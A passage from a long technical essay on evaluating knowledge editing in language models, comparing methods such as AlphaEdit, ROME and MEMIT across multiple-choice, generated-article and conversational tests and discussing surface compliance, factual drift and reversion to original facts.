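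Much of this damage doesn't show in the answers. When a judge model graded the unrelated questions, AlphaEdit scored 42.1% and the unedited model 44.4%. But AlphaEdit's scores on MMLU and several language-understanding tests fell steadily as Gu and colleagues increased the number of edits to 20,000.

Text in the prompt can also easily override the edited fact. When the prompt included text supporting the old answer, the model edited with AlphaEdit picked the new answer only 5.9% of the time, less often than the unedited model did with the same text (14.0%). Text supporting a third, false answer reduced the share to 53.6%. In the 14 Irene example, this text credits the discovery to the astronomer Karl Ludwig Harding. Irrelevant text, such as a description of a country house in the Scottish Borders, had a much smaller effect (69.4%).

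In another experiment, the researchers changed the same 1,000 facts three times, first to the correct answer, then to a false one, and then back. These are the shares of questions on which the model picked whichever answer was the current target:

| Method | First edit (correct answer) | Second edit (false answer) | Third edit (correct answer again) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
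| RLEdit | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
| UltraEdit | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

None of the methods returned to its first result, and RLEdit ended below the unedited model's 33.7%. Gu and colleagues attribute this to traces left by the conflicting edits. The cause could also be cumulative damage from editing in general, because the model had received 3,000 edits by the third round. They don't report a comparison with 3,000 edits to different facts, which would separate the two explanations.

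The 8% results in the second round have no baseline, so they may be less dramatic than they look. The unedited model's 33.7% is how often it chose correct answers, which it may have partly known. It would probably have chosen the false answers much less often.

### Formats in which editing lowers the score

Huang and colleagues compared formats more broadly in their benchmark, HalluEditBench. It covers seven editing methods (FT-L, FT-M, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, GRACE and in-context editing) and three models (Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Mistral-v0.3-7B), with around 2,000 factual errors for each model. GPT-4o wrote the test questions and the researchers checked them by hand.

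One of Llama3-8B's errors was to name "Pierrepont Hill" as the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago. After an edit to the correct answer, El Cerro del Aripo, the model gets these questions:

- **Yes question:** Is El Cerro del Aripo the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?
- **No question:** Is Pierrepont Hill the highest point of Trinidad and Tobago?
- **Multiple choice:** the original question with four options, namely the correct answer, the model's old answer, Mount Kilimanjaro and Mount Everest.
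- **Reversed question:** Which country has El Cerro del Aripo as its highest point?

The last question in the set is a reworded version of the original. The reversed question is the only new format in which the model still has to produce a name, this time the subject's.

Before the edit, the models' score on the original question was zero by design, but in the other formats it was not. A model that wrongly named Pierrepont Hill might still say "yes" to El Cerro del Aripo or pick it from the list. Some of these correct answers reflect knowledge that the original question failed to bring out, and some are luck. Huang and colleagues score yes and no questions separately, which is useful because a model that says "yes" to everything gets every yes question right and every no question wrong.

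Averaged over the five question types, every method except in-context editing either raised these starting scores only marginally or lowered them. FT-L and LoRA lowered the score on some question types. GRACE lowered it on all of them, although it had the best score of the seven methods on the original question.

GRACE's score can change only if its lookup finds a match for the prompt, so a lower score means that the lookup found one and substituted something that made the answer worse. The stored value is meant to make the model write "El Cerro del Aripo", which doesn't help when the right reply is "No" or "C". GRACE failed in the opposite way in Yang and colleagues' test, where an added instruction apparently stopped the lookup from matching.

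Other methods may also fail by pushing the new answer into places where it doesn't belong. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) tests this with negation. If an edit makes "English" the answer to a question, then "English" should not be the answer to the negated question. Likewise, a model edited on the negated statement shouldn't answer "English" to the positive question. As expected, the methods scored very high when the edit and the question were both positive or both negative. The mismatched pairs should have scored very low, but they didn't. The paper concludes that most of the apparent success comes from shortcuts rather than the meaning of the edited sentence.

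Such a shortcut would explain why an edited model can do well on the original question and badly on a yes/no question. It would explain surface compliance less well. If a model responds to the tower's name with "Rome" whatever the question, we might expect it to favour the option containing "Rome", but the models edited with RLEdit and UltraEdit mostly didn't.

### A different format, a different winner

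Huang and colleagues' results for GRACE show that formats differ in more than difficulty. If difficulty were the only difference, all methods would lose points together and their ranking would stay the same. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (Pohl, Ploner and Akbik, 2025) shows that the ranking can change even when the questions and edits are identical and only the scoring differs.

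They compared MEMIT, LoRA, in-context editing and a "context retriever", which searches a store of edits and puts the four closest matches in the prompt. Each method made 16 edits at a time on two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL. These are the results for GPT-J on 2,048 CounterFact items:

| Method | Teacher-forced tokens | "Multiple choice" | Generated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context retriever | 36.5% | 80.0% | 50.5% |
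| In-context editing | 39.1% | 79.4% | 51.1% |
| MEMIT | 31.2% | 86.6% | 46.2% |
| LoRA | 35.6% | 68.8% | 44.2% |
| No edit | 9.5% | 61.4% | 20.0% |

MEMIT scores highest of the four methods under "multiple choice" scoring, which is standard for CounterFact and which MEMIT's developers used. It comes last under teacher forcing, and third when the model writes 20 tokens and a program searches them for the answer. Pohl and colleagues describe it as the worst in both cases, but in their tables LoRA scores slightly lower on generated text. The pattern is the same for GPT2-XL, although MEMIT's multiple-choice lead there is only about one point.

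In this scoring, "multiple choice" is another name for the lenient test from CounterFact, which only compares the probabilities of the old and new answers. The two answers never appear together in the prompt, and the model doesn't output a letter. MEMIT probably benefits from this test because its edits often make the new answer more probable than the old one while some third answer remains the most probable.

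The unedited model scores 61.4% because the test includes questions about neighbouring subjects, where the old answer is still right. MEMIT improves on that baseline by 25 points and LoRA by 7.

The choice of scoring can determine whether editing appears to help. On RippleEdits, a dataset about the consequences of edits, the unedited GPT-J scored lowest under teacher forcing (35.3%, against 62.6% for in-context editing) but scored higher than all four editing methods on generated text (54.3%).

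A program that searches generated text for the answer makes errors of its own. One edited model had to complete "Alcide De Gasperi worked in" with "Rome". It wrote about his years in the Italian Parliament and his time as prime minister, then gave Rome as his place of birth, and the program counted this as a success. People who checked 200 such items found that the program had missed few correct answers, but that it accepted wrong ones more often once the text exceeded about 30 tokens.

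Even unedited models can score very differently on the two kinds of "multiple choice" test. In *Models Know Models Best*, Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 22 models the same questions with lettered options and with probability scoring. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the models averaged 77.8% with letters and 41.5% by probability. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a short scene, they averaged 34.4% with letters and 70.8% by probability. An editing method that scores best in Pohl and colleagues' "multiple choice" column might therefore do badly on Gu and colleagues' test, but neither study used both kinds of test.

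### How much of the gap would exist without an edit?

One objection to reading results like these as surface compliance is that models are inconsistent across formats anyway, so perhaps the edit is fine and the multiple-choice test is unreliable. This objection has three versions, and the evidence differs for each.

**Option order.** Language models can favour an option because of its position. Gu and colleagues' standard prompt always lists the old answer as A and the new one as B, so a preference for A could be mistaken for a preference for the original fact. They checked this by swapping the order in three wordings of the prompt. The share of new answers changed from 38.4% to 40.7% with two options, and from 51.3% to 50.0% with three. Order therefore matters little for the unedited model, the only one they tested. Editing changes thousands of weights, which could give the model a preference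 for "A" that it didn't have before. Asking the edited model every question in both orders would show whether this happens. In Huang and colleagues' examples, the position of the right answer varies from question to question, but they don't report repeating a question in a different order. Pohl and colleagues avoid the problem because their test has no list of options.

The models' small size probably doesn't stop them from matching a multiple-choice answer to its letter. Gu and colleagues found that the unedited model picked the new answer 88.5% of the time when the prompt contained text supporting it, so it could handle the format. In HalluEditBench, in-context editing was the only method that clearly improved the average over the five question types, which also suggests that the models can handle new formats. They can use a new fact in a new format if it is in the prompt, but they have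 trouble when it is only in the weights.

Even knowledge from normal training doesn't carry over reliably from one format to another. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, rewrote 11,842 exam questions as multiple-choice, true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open-ended questions. Each format had three wordings, and a model succeeded in a format if it got at least two of them right. GLM4-9B succeeded in at least one format on 76.7% of the questions, but in all four on only 12.1%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 67.1% and 6.7%.

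The contrast is smaller than it looks, because a model that guesses on every true/false and four-option question, and never writes a correct answer, would still succeed in at least one format about 58% of the time. A fairer starting point is the 24.8% of questions on which GLM4-9B, an ordinary model, could fill in the blank. It failed in at least one other format on about half of those. Some of those failures come from the rewriting, since human checkers found that about 8% of the rewritten questions didn't keep the original answer. Larger models were more consistent. GLM4-32B succeeded in all four formats on 26.0% of the questions, and Llama-3.1-70B on 15.3%.

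Small changes in wording can matter as much as the format. In *Is Large Language Model Performance on Reasoning Tasks Impacted by Different Ways Questions Are Asked?* (2025), GPT-3.5 judged proposed answers to mathematics problems. Its accuracy was 75.7% when the prompt asked for "True or False" and 49.0%, no better than guessing, when it asked for "Yes or No". The difference disappeared when the prompt told the model to solve the problem first. The models in HalluEditBench are not much newer than GPT-3.5, so their yes/no scores may have the same weakness.

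Question format also affects newer models. *ClinEdge* (2026) gave seven multimodal models six medical cases, each as a multiple-choice question and as a free response. The verdict on a model changed with the format in 16 of 42 comparisons. Ten changes favoured the free response and six favoured multiple choice, so neither format was reliably easier. The sample is small, and six of the ten changes favouring the free response came from a single case about the cervical spine.

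*LongAudioSpan* (2026), which tests five commercial models on long recordings, found a clearer direction. On 19% of the items a model passed only in multiple choice, and on 6% it passed only with an open answer. This is to be expected if recognising an answer is easier than recalling it and guessing sometimes works. In surface compliance, models write the answer but then fail to recognise it, so ordinary format sensitivity of this kind would have hidden the effect instead of producing it.

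In Gu and colleagues' test, one of the wrong options is always the answer the model would have given before the edit, which is not usually true of an ordinary exam. The best comparison is therefore their own unedited model. If the table does report the two-option test, that model picked its original answer only 66.3% of the time and the unfamiliar one 33.7% of the time.

A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose an edited model is exactly as unreliable, so that it picks whichever answer it would write 66.3% of the time, and that it would write the old answer wherever the edit failed. RLEdit's model, which writes the new answer for 72.5% of the edits, should then pick it in

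$$0.725 \times 66.3\% + 0.275 \times 33.7\% \approx 57\%$$

of the questions. The actual figure was 41.9%. For UltraEdit the same calculation gives 53%, and the actual figure was 37.3%. Ordinary unreliability would thus account for about half of RLEdit's 31-point gap and about a quarter of UltraEdit's 21-point gap. Some 15 points remain in each case. That may be an underestimate, because the new answers are correct and should be easier to stick to than the unedited model's mistakes. AlphaEdit's model, at 79.4%, did much better than the 59% that the calculation predicts.

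Training can reduce some of this inconsistency. When Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained GLM4-9B on questions in all four formats, the share it solved in every format rose from 12.1% to 19.6%. Training on multiple-choice questions alone, with about half as many examples, raised its multiple-choice accuracy by more than five points but left the share solved in every format at 12.1%. A mixed set of the same size, with only 30% of the questions in all four formats, raised that share to between 17% and 18%. The editing methods in these comparisons mostly use one sentence or question in one format to insert a fact. These results suggest that showing the model the new fact in several formats would help more than repeating it in one, although Liu, Zheng and colleagues trained on exam questions, not edits.

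## What happens to an edit across a whole article

An article about the Eiffel Tower can mention or imply the tower's location many times. The model may name the city in the first sentence, refer to it again in a paragraph about the view, and use it later to give directions. As it writes, the model gets no questions about the edited fact, and everything it has already written becomes part of its input.

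Rosati and colleagues did the first study of edits in texts of this length in 2024. They edited GPT2-XL, GPT-J and two versions of Llama 2, and for comparison they put the edited facts in GPT-4's prompt. These models are all old, so the results may not hold for current ones.

### Two articles for each edit

The model writes two articles for each edit in the study. For the edit that puts the Eiffel Tower in Rome, one article is about the tower and the other is about the Champ de Mars, the park where the tower stands. The first prompt lists the tower's city, country, location and architect as topics to cover, and the second lists the park's city, country, nearby landmarks and restaurants. The prompts don't give the facts, so the model has to supply them. It writes each article without seeing the other.

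To find the second topic, Rosati and colleagues searched Wikidata for the entity with the most links to both the subject and the original answer. The Champ de Mars is a hard test because it is closely linked to both the tower and Paris. The search produced 3,867 pairs of prompts from CounterFact and 3,522 from zsRE. The main experiments use 100 edits from CounterFact and 100 facts from zsRE. Each zsRE fact has both a false and a true edit, for a total of 300 edits and 600 articles.

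The models chose their words partly at random, favoring more probable ones. Rosati and colleagues first had them always choose the most probable word, but the scores were much worse. Random choice matters for an edit because "Paris" can appear in an article even where "Rome" is more probable.

Raters scored five qualities from 1 to 7:

- **Edit consistency:** the main article reads as if the new fact were true, and the related article doesn't contradict it.
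- **Factual consistency:** most other facts about the two subjects are still as they were.
- **Internal consistency:** neither article contradicts itself or the other one.
- **Topicality:** each article stays on its subject.
- **Naturalness:** both articles sound like human writing.

A separate classifier checks whether an article supports a single claim, contradicts it or does neither. The claim might be "The Eiffel Tower is located in Rome", the same sentence with Paris, or "The Eiffel Tower was completed in 1889". Four of the researchers labelled 726 pairs of articles and claims by hand, then trained a small language model on the labels to act as the classifier. It matched the human labels 85% of the time.

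### What the raters agreed on

For the human ratings, Rosati and colleagues used 12 CounterFact edits and three versions of each pair of articles. The unedited Llama-2-7b-chat wrote one version, the same model edited with ROME wrote another, and the researchers wrote the third as if the edit were true. Eight computer science graduate students gave 648 ratings in all. Their agreement was about 0.3 on Krippendorff's alpha, a scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement. Replacing four of the surveys raised agreement only to 0.348.

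The students' agreement varied widely by question. It was 0.55 for edit consistency, 0.21 for both factual consistency and naturalness, and 0.09 for topicality. It was 0.01 for contradictions between the two articles and −0.02 for contradictions within an article, so on these two questions the students agreed no more than they would have by chance.

The wording of the instructions probably contributed to this. The students had to ignore the old and new facts when they judged whether an article contradicted itself. Taken literally, this means they shouldn't count it as a contradiction when an article puts the Champ de Mars in Rome and then calls it a popular attraction in Paris, yet the instructions give almost the same example for the lowest score. The ratings for internal consistency therefore can't show how often old and new facts clash within a text.

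Because 648 human ratings were too few to train an automatic rater, Rosati and colleagues had GPT-4 rate another set of articles using the same questions. They trained a small model on GPT-4's ratings and later added the human ones. The model's agreement with people was 0.78 for edit consistency, 0.45 for factual consistency, and 0.12 for internal consistency. All the article scores below come from this model, and only those for edit consistency and factual consistency are reliable enough to interpret.

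### Scores for Llama 2

These are the average scores for Llama-2-7b-chat over all 300 edits, with GPT-4 in the last row. "FT" is fine-tuning with a limit on how much the weights can change.

| Method | New fact, main article | New fact, related article | Other facts, main article | Other facts, related article |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 2.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.7 |
| ROME | 5.4 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 3.9 |
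| MEMIT | 5.4 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| FT | 5.1 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| IKE | 4.7 | 3.4 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| MEND | 3.1 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 4.6 |
| GPT-4, edit in prompt | 5.2 | 5.1 | 3.2 | 6.1 |

ROME raised agreement with the edit from 2.2 to 5.4 in the main article, but only to 3.5 in the related article. Agreement with other true facts about the subject fell from 3.5 to 1.9.

Few articles can have scored near ROME's average of 5.4, which would indicate mild agreement. The scores had a standard deviation of 2.6, and the largest possible with that average is about 2.65, which would require every score to be 1 or 7. Allowing for rounding, at most about one article in seven scored in between. So roughly three main articles in four fully adopted the edit, and most of the others failed completely on this question.

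The related articles are harder to interpret, because an article can avoid contradicting the edit by not mentioning it. The unedited GPT-J and Llama 2 with ROME both averaged 3.5 on these articles. GPT-J's scores varied little, probably because its articles seldom mentioned the edited fact and got middling scores. The scores for Llama 2 with ROME varied much more, so its average probably combines articles that reflect the edit with articles that contradict it.

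The fall from 3.5 to 1.9 is an example of factual drift, in which an edit changes facts it was not meant to change. The edited model must be compared with the unedited one, because small models get many details wrong in any article they write, and Llama 2 scored only 3.5 before the edit.

Rosati and colleagues single out ROME and MEMIT for high drift, but in this table fine-tuning caused nearly as much. MEND caused almost none, but it often failed to make the edit. IKE, which puts the new fact in the prompt, appears to make the edit and limit drift, with scores of 4.7 for the edit and 3.4 for other facts. However, its success depended on the dataset. On CounterFact it scored only 2.5 for the edit, compared with 1.2 for the unedited model, so the edit was too weak to cause much drift. On false edits from zsRE it did much better, with 5.4 for the edit and 2.9 for other facts.

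Even GPT-4 sometimes rejected an edit. One prompt included the edited fact that the Econlockhatchee River, in Florida, flows into the Wadbilliga. GPT-4's main article called this incorrect because the Wadbilliga is in Australia, but its related article presented the same claim as a recent clarification.

The type of edit also made a difference. With ROME, agreement with other facts in the main article fell from 4.0 to 1.4 on CounterFact's false edits. When the edit corrected a zsRE fact, the score fell only from 3.2 to 2.4, and in the related article it rose from 4.1 to 4.5. This may be because true corrections conflict less with the model's existing knowledge. Llama 2 already answered 58% of these questions correctly before the edit. The scoring also favours true edits, because their consequences are true and can raise the score, while the consequences of a false edit contradict the reference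 facts.

### Short tests are a poor guide to articles

Rosati and colleagues also ran the four usual short tests, and the results differ sharply from the article scores. These are some of the results on CounterFact:

| Model and method | Success on the short test | New fact in the main article | Same score without an edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEND | 91% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| GPT-J, IKE | 92% | 1.4 | 1.1 |
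| Llama-2-7b-chat, ROME | 97% | 5.6 | 1.2 |
| Llama-2-7b-chat, FT | 31% | 5.9 | 1.2 |

On GPT-J, MEND succeeded on 91% of the short prompts but had almost no effect on the articles. Fine-tuning on Llama 2 scored low on the short prompts but had the highest article score of all. Its articles were poor, however, averaging 3.6 for naturalness. In one about the British politician Tony Benn, the new answer is present only because the model writes "Boston" everywhere. Benn is a "Bostonian", served in "Boston in 1986" and has "Boston and Boston" for parents.

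Across individual edits, edit consistency had a correlation of 0.10 with success on the edited prompt, 0.13 with generalization, and 0.17 with both locality and portability. Factual and internal consistency had correlations between −0.08 and 0.05 with the short-test scores, so the usual tests barely predict whether the other facts in an article will stay correct. For example, ROME on Llama 2 scored 94% for locality on CounterFact but only 1.4 for other facts in the main article. Locality tests check facts about other subjects, but much of the damage in an article is to facts about the edited subject.

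Unreliable ratings weaken any correlation, so noise in the ratings could explain part of this result. If the short scores contain no error, the observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the ratings' reliability. If we treat the agreement of 0.45 for factual consistency as its reliability, correcting a correlation of 0.05 raises it to about 0.07, which is still negligible. The ratings for internal consistency are so unreliable that we can't conclude anything from a low correlation.

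*ScEdit* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) later found something similar when it asked edited models to write short how-to instructions. Ratings of how well the instructions followed the edit had no notable correlation with efficacy. But nearly every edit passed the efficacy test, so the efficacy scores varied too little to predict much.

### How old and new facts mix

For their error analysis, Rosati and colleagues read 200 results from CounterFact, the 20 lowest-rated for each combination of five methods and two models. The examples therefore show what can go wrong, but not how often. They include four kinds of mixing that an overall score would not distinguish.

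In the simplest kind of inconsistency, one sentence contradicts another. After an edit with MEMIT, Llama 2 attributed the iPod Touch to Nintendo and dated it to 2001. In the next sentence, it called the iPod a portable media player developed by Apple, returning to the original fact without reconciling it with the new one.

A model can also keep both the original and the edited fact without contradicting itself outright. According to one article about Korsele, a place in Sweden, Swedish is widely spoken there because it is an official language of Finland, but Finnish is the main language of most residents. Rosati and colleagues count this as a success, but it would fail under Park and colleagues' ban on the original answer.

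An edited model sometimes invents a new person or thing with the old name. One edit with MEMIT changed the birthplace of the French writer Paul Guimard to Russia. The main article then described a French cosplayer born in Russia in 1985. The related article, about the writer Benoîte Groult, still described Guimard as a writer and a friend of hers. It gave Groult's dates as 1920 to 2007, so the two articles seem to be about different men.

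In the last kind, the subject gradually changes. One article begins with Milan as the capital and largest city of Japan, but later sentences are about the legislature and governor of "Tokyo" and don't mention Milan again. In another, the "Marathon Oil Tower" becomes the "Empire Building", and the topic shifts to a white cat on the second floor. A name can also change a few letters at a time, as when "Delon" becomes "Deloy" and then "Deloyg".

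A check for contradictions between sentences would catch the iPod article but could miss the others. The passage about the cosplayer may be consistent, so a reader can find the mistake only by comparing it with what the model wrote about Guimard before the edit or in the related article. In the Milan article, the sentences about Tokyo don't contradict those about Milan because they no longer mention it, so the article needs a check on whether each sentence is still about the subject of the edit.

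The claim classifier could in principle find some mixed articles. It is told to label an article as contradicting a claim if any part does, even when another part supports it. The iPod article would therefore contradict both the claim that Nintendo made the device and the claim that Apple did. Rosati and colleagues report how often articles contradict claims, but not how often the same article contradicts both versions of the edited fact.

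### Which other facts should change?

If an edit places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, the tower should also be in Italy, but the instructions for the human ratings treat this as an error. In one of their examples, an article that puts the tower in Rome, Italy gets the lowest score for factual consistency because one of the old facts is that the tower is in France. Some of the measured drift therefore consists of changes that should follow from the edit.

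The Champ de Mars is a harder case, because the edit alone doesn't determine where the park should be. Here is how three possible articles about it would do:

| What the article says | Agreement with the edit | Agreement with old facts about the park |
|---|---|---|
| The park is in Rome, near the Eiffel Tower | Highest score | Lowest score |
| The park is in Paris, near the Eiffel Tower | Lowest score | Highest score |
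| The park is in Paris, with no mention of the tower | No contradiction | Correct city, but a landmark is missing |

The scores for the first two articles come from the examples in the rating instructions. The scores for the third are inferred from the wording of the questions. The same sentence earns the first article the highest score on one question and the lowest on another. Whether that article is a good result depends on whether the whole neighbourhood is now in Rome or only the tower.

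One way to decide which other facts should change is to provide a story behind the edit. *From Fact Overwriting to Knowledge Evolution* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a diplomatic agreement under which workers dismantle the Eiffel Tower and move it to Rome. The park is then still in Paris but has lost its main landmark. The architect and the year of completion stay the same, and the tower was still built for the Paris exhibition. An evaluator could sort an article's facts into those that must change, those that must not, and those that the story leaves open, and score only the first two groups.

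Rosati and colleagues concede that "factual drift might be a desirable feature of model editing" when an edit should have wider effects. They use two separate scores to measure the trade-off between making an edit and preserving other facts. They are less clear about which wider changes are acceptable. After an edit moved the actress Jeanne Moreau's birthplace to Poland, the related article gave Krakow as the birthplace of her teacher, Denis d'Inès. They class this as changing too much. Another edit put the philosopher Martin Buber's birth in Bangalore. The model wrote that he spoke Kannada at home, which is likely given that birthplace, and that he took his doctorate at Bangalore University, which his birthplace doesn't determine. They class this as a good edit.

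Proper consequences of the edit can't account for all of the drift, though. An edit that moved the band Barren Earth to Sydney also changed its members and musical style, which the move wouldn't plausibly explain. The average scores also suggest this. ROME's related articles scored 3.5 for agreement with the edit and 3.9 for agreement with other facts. If they had lost points on other facts only because they moved things like the Champ de Mars to fit the edit, they should have scored well for agreement with the edit. GPT-4, with the edit in its prompt, scored 5.1 and 6.1, so a sufficiently capable model can do well on both.

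More recent evidence suggests one cause of improper drift. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* tested edited models on questions about a different property of the same subject. After an edit with MEMIT, Llama-3.1-8B preferred the edit's new answer to the correct one in 73% of cases, compared with 18% when the question was about the same property of a different subject. The edit had apparently linked the subject's name to the new answer, regardless of the question. For questions about a different property of the same subject, the rates were 88% for fine-tuning, 57% for ROME and 26% for MEND. These results fit Rosati and colleagues' table, in which MEND caused much less drift than the other three.

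Part of this problem may be avoidable. ROME, MEMIT and most of their successors compute the subject's new internal code in unusually large steps, which can push it far outside the normal range. When the same paper reduced MEMIT's step size from 0.5 to 0.01, MEMIT outperformed a version designed specifically to prevent such unwanted links.

Other researchers study the changes that should follow from an edit. *K-Edit* (Markowitz, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2025) uses a graph of connected facts to find others that an edit affects, and adds edits for those too. This improved answers to multi-step questions. *Benchmarking Knowledge Editing using Logical Rules* (2026) derives questions from logical rules and checks whether the edited model's answers fit them. Both papers use short answers, so neither measures whether the consequences appear consistently in an article.

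### How small risks add up

Even a reliable edit can fail somewhere in a long text. Suppose that each time an article mentions the edited fact, the model reverts to the original with probability $p$. If the article has $n$ mentions and they are independent, the chance of at least one reversion is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

Suppose an edited model has an independent 5% chance of stating the old fact at each mention (an illustrative figure, not a measured rate). In an article with ten mentions, the chance that the old fact appears at least once is $1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$. A model that gets 95% of its mentions right would therefore still include the old fact in about 40% of such articles. The figure would be 14% with three mentions and 64% with twenty.

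Mentions in a real article are unlikely to be independent. Without assuming independence, a 5% chance of reverting to the old fact at each of ten mentions tells us only that between 5% and 50% of articles contain the old fact. The share is 5% if the reversions all occur in the same articles, and 50% if no article has more than one.

Fewer articles contain the old fact if some edits revert more often than others. Suppose half of the edits never revert and the other half revert at 10% of mentions. The average is still 5%, but only about 33% of articles contain the old fact, because all the reversions are in half of them. Reversions are likely to be concentrated in this way. In Rosati and colleagues' study, ROME's main articles mostly got either the highest or the lowest score for the edit. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* found a similar pattern when Qwen3.5-9B,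 a much newer model, answered two-step questions after an edit with ROME. A judge gave 56.7% of the answers the highest score and 24.2% the lowest, with less than a fifth in between.

More articles will contain the old fact if the risk varies between mentions. If nine of the ten mentions have a 1% risk and one has a 41% risk, the average is still 5%, but about 46% of articles would contain the old fact. Some contexts seem to be especially risky. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (2025) describes a model that had been edited to change its answer about who is president of the United States. The model gave the new answer to the plain question but reverted to the old one when the prompt also contained the question "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?" In an article about the Eiffel Tower, a sentence about the Seine or the exhibition of 1889 could have a similar effect.

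Each mention can also affect later ones. Once the model has written "Rome", the word is in its input, much as if someone had stated the edit in the prompt. This could make "Rome" more likely at the next mention, but it could also lead to a correction. Li and colleagues measured how often a model gives the new answer and then retracts it in the same response. For five editing methods on Llama-3.1-8B, this happened in 4.1% to 29.3% of responses to direct questions. With AlphaEdit, for example, a response first placed the tower in Rome, then retracted this and placed it in Paris. The rates were much higher when the prompt contained both answers and a request for more detail about the subject.

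Li and colleagues also made unedited models begin their responses with the new answer. Qwen-2.5-7B then retracted it up to 95.6% of the time. When the prompt included a story explaining the change, such as the tower's move under a diplomatic agreement, the rate fell to 6.6%. Li and colleagues interpret the retractions as a basic flaw in any method that inserts an isolated fact. A simpler explanation is that the model had not been edited and was correcting a statement it had good reason to reject.

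Evidence from unedited models is more reassuring, but it concerns errors about different facts. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, had GPT-4o write biographies and checked every claim. An error in one claim made an error in the next only slightly more likely, with a correlation of about 0.1, and the effect disappeared after that. They also changed a correct fact in the first sentence, such as a date of birth, and let the model continue. The accuracy of the second sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and the remaining text was no worse overall. But a wrong birth date may have little influence on a list of films, and these results don't show whether an article that has once placed the tower in Paris will do so again.

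### Newer tests of long texts

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to repeat Rosati and colleagues' comparison on newer models, using paired articles and judging each claim separately. Researchers do test longer outputs, but they usually give the whole text a single verdict, as in *EtCon*. Li and colleagues' retraction rate comes closer because it detects a conflict within a response, but it covers only the edited fact, not the surrounding ones.

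ScEdit, probably the closest successor, uses GPT-4 to score the consistency of instructions written by Llama-3-8B. GPT-4 was told to give 1 if the old and new answers both appear and it is unclear which the text relies on, and 7 if only one or neither appears. If GPT-4 used only these two scores, the averages imply that about 7% of the texts were mixed after an edit with ROME, 5% after MEMIT, 16% when the new fact was in the prompt, and 2% without any edit. These estimates are rough, because three human raters who applied the same criteria agreed slightly less than chance would predict (−0.09). The texts are also very short, with at most nine steps of fewer than eight words each, so the old fact could reappear in many more places in a full article.

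Several other papers edit a model with a whole passage instead of a single fact. *ManiEdit* (2026) compares the model's response with a reference text and adds questions about specific details. *Improving Atomic-Fact Recall via Focused Views in Unstructured Knowledge Editing* (2026) also tests individual facts with short questions. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) includes biographies among its tests and scores other long passages by overlap and similarity with a reference. A text can closely resemble its reference and still name the wrong city, since replacing "Rome" with "Paris" changes only one word.

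The tools for a claim-by-claim test already exist. Zhao and colleagues' method splits a text into single claims and checks each one against Wikipedia, then against a web search if Wikipedia doesn't support it. It agreed with human checkers on 89% of claims and cost about seven cents per text. For an edited model, checking against Wikipedia would mark every correct mention of Rome as an error. The evaluator would instead need a list of what should be true after the edit, and would have to decide what that list says about the Champ de Mars.

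## Edited facts in conversation

In a conversation, unlike in an article the model writes by itself, another speaker writes part of the text the model reads after the first prompt. Suppose a model has been edited to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A user planning a trip may ask about the Seine and the Louvre before asking about the tower, so the input already contains a good deal about Paris. The model's answer, "Rome", then becomes part of the input for the next question. The user can also return to the tower later, perhaps calling it "it", or object that the tower is surely in Paris.

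Talk of the Seine favours the original fact, but the model's own earlier answer of "Rome" may favour the new one, as in an article. A user's objection instead tests whether the model gives way to the user, which it may do regardless of what is stored in its weights.

### Fifty conversations about false facts

In an early study, *On the Robustness of Editing Large Language Models*, Ma, Ju and colleagues (2024) tested an edited model in conversation. They used MEMIT to install false facts from the MQuAKE dataset in Llama-2-7B-chat, one at a time, and studied 50 successful edits. GPT-4 played the user for up to five rounds.

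GPT-4's instructions use the example of an edit that changes Jordan from a basketball player to a baseball player. GPT-4 should first ask what Jordan is famous for, to check that the edit worked. It should then ask about closely related things, such as whether the edited model has heard of the king of basketball, and end by asking again whether Jordan played basketball or baseball. Human annotators read the finished conversations and marked contradictions and fabrications.

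In 38% of the 50 conversations, the model gave the new answer, later denied it and returned to the original. In another 22%, it denied the new answer but didn't settle on the original. The annotators found no such confusion in 36%. The paper doesn't account for the remaining two conversations. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval around the 38% is wide, running from about 26% to 52%.

Obvious fabrications appeared in 78% of the conversations. In one, the model listed China among the countries bordering the United Kingdom, "across the Pacific Ocean". In 16%, it said a real person or thing was fictional. For example, it called the actress Ellie Kemper a character played by Elizabeth Banks.

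The model fabricated details in 78% of conversations both when it kept to its answer and when it became confused. This doesn't support Ma and colleagues' view that it fabricates to support its confusion or to avoid answering. They report that 8% of conversations had neither problem, which must mean 4 of all 50, since 8% of the 18 unconfused ones isn't a whole number. Fabrications therefore appeared in 14 of those 18 conversations and in 25 of the other 32. Llama-2-7B-chat is a small model that invents details even without edits, and the paper gives no count for the unedited model, so it is unclear how much of the 78% the edits caused.

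The 38% doesn't isolate the effect of conversation either. GPT-4's last question names both the old and the new answer, which makes it close to a two-option test, and edited models often fail those even without a prior conversation. The phrase "the king of basketball" also mentions the original sport. To measure the effect of the earlier rounds alone, the researchers would have had to start a new conversation with the same final question.

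### How the model loses the author of *Misery*

One of the edits changed the author of the novel *Misery* from Stephen King to Richard Dawkins. At first the edit holds, and the model names Dawkins as the author. The user then asks about Dawkins's main profession, and the model correctly answers that he is a biologist, a fact the edit was not meant to change. With both answers in the conversation, the model retracts the first and attributes the novel to King.

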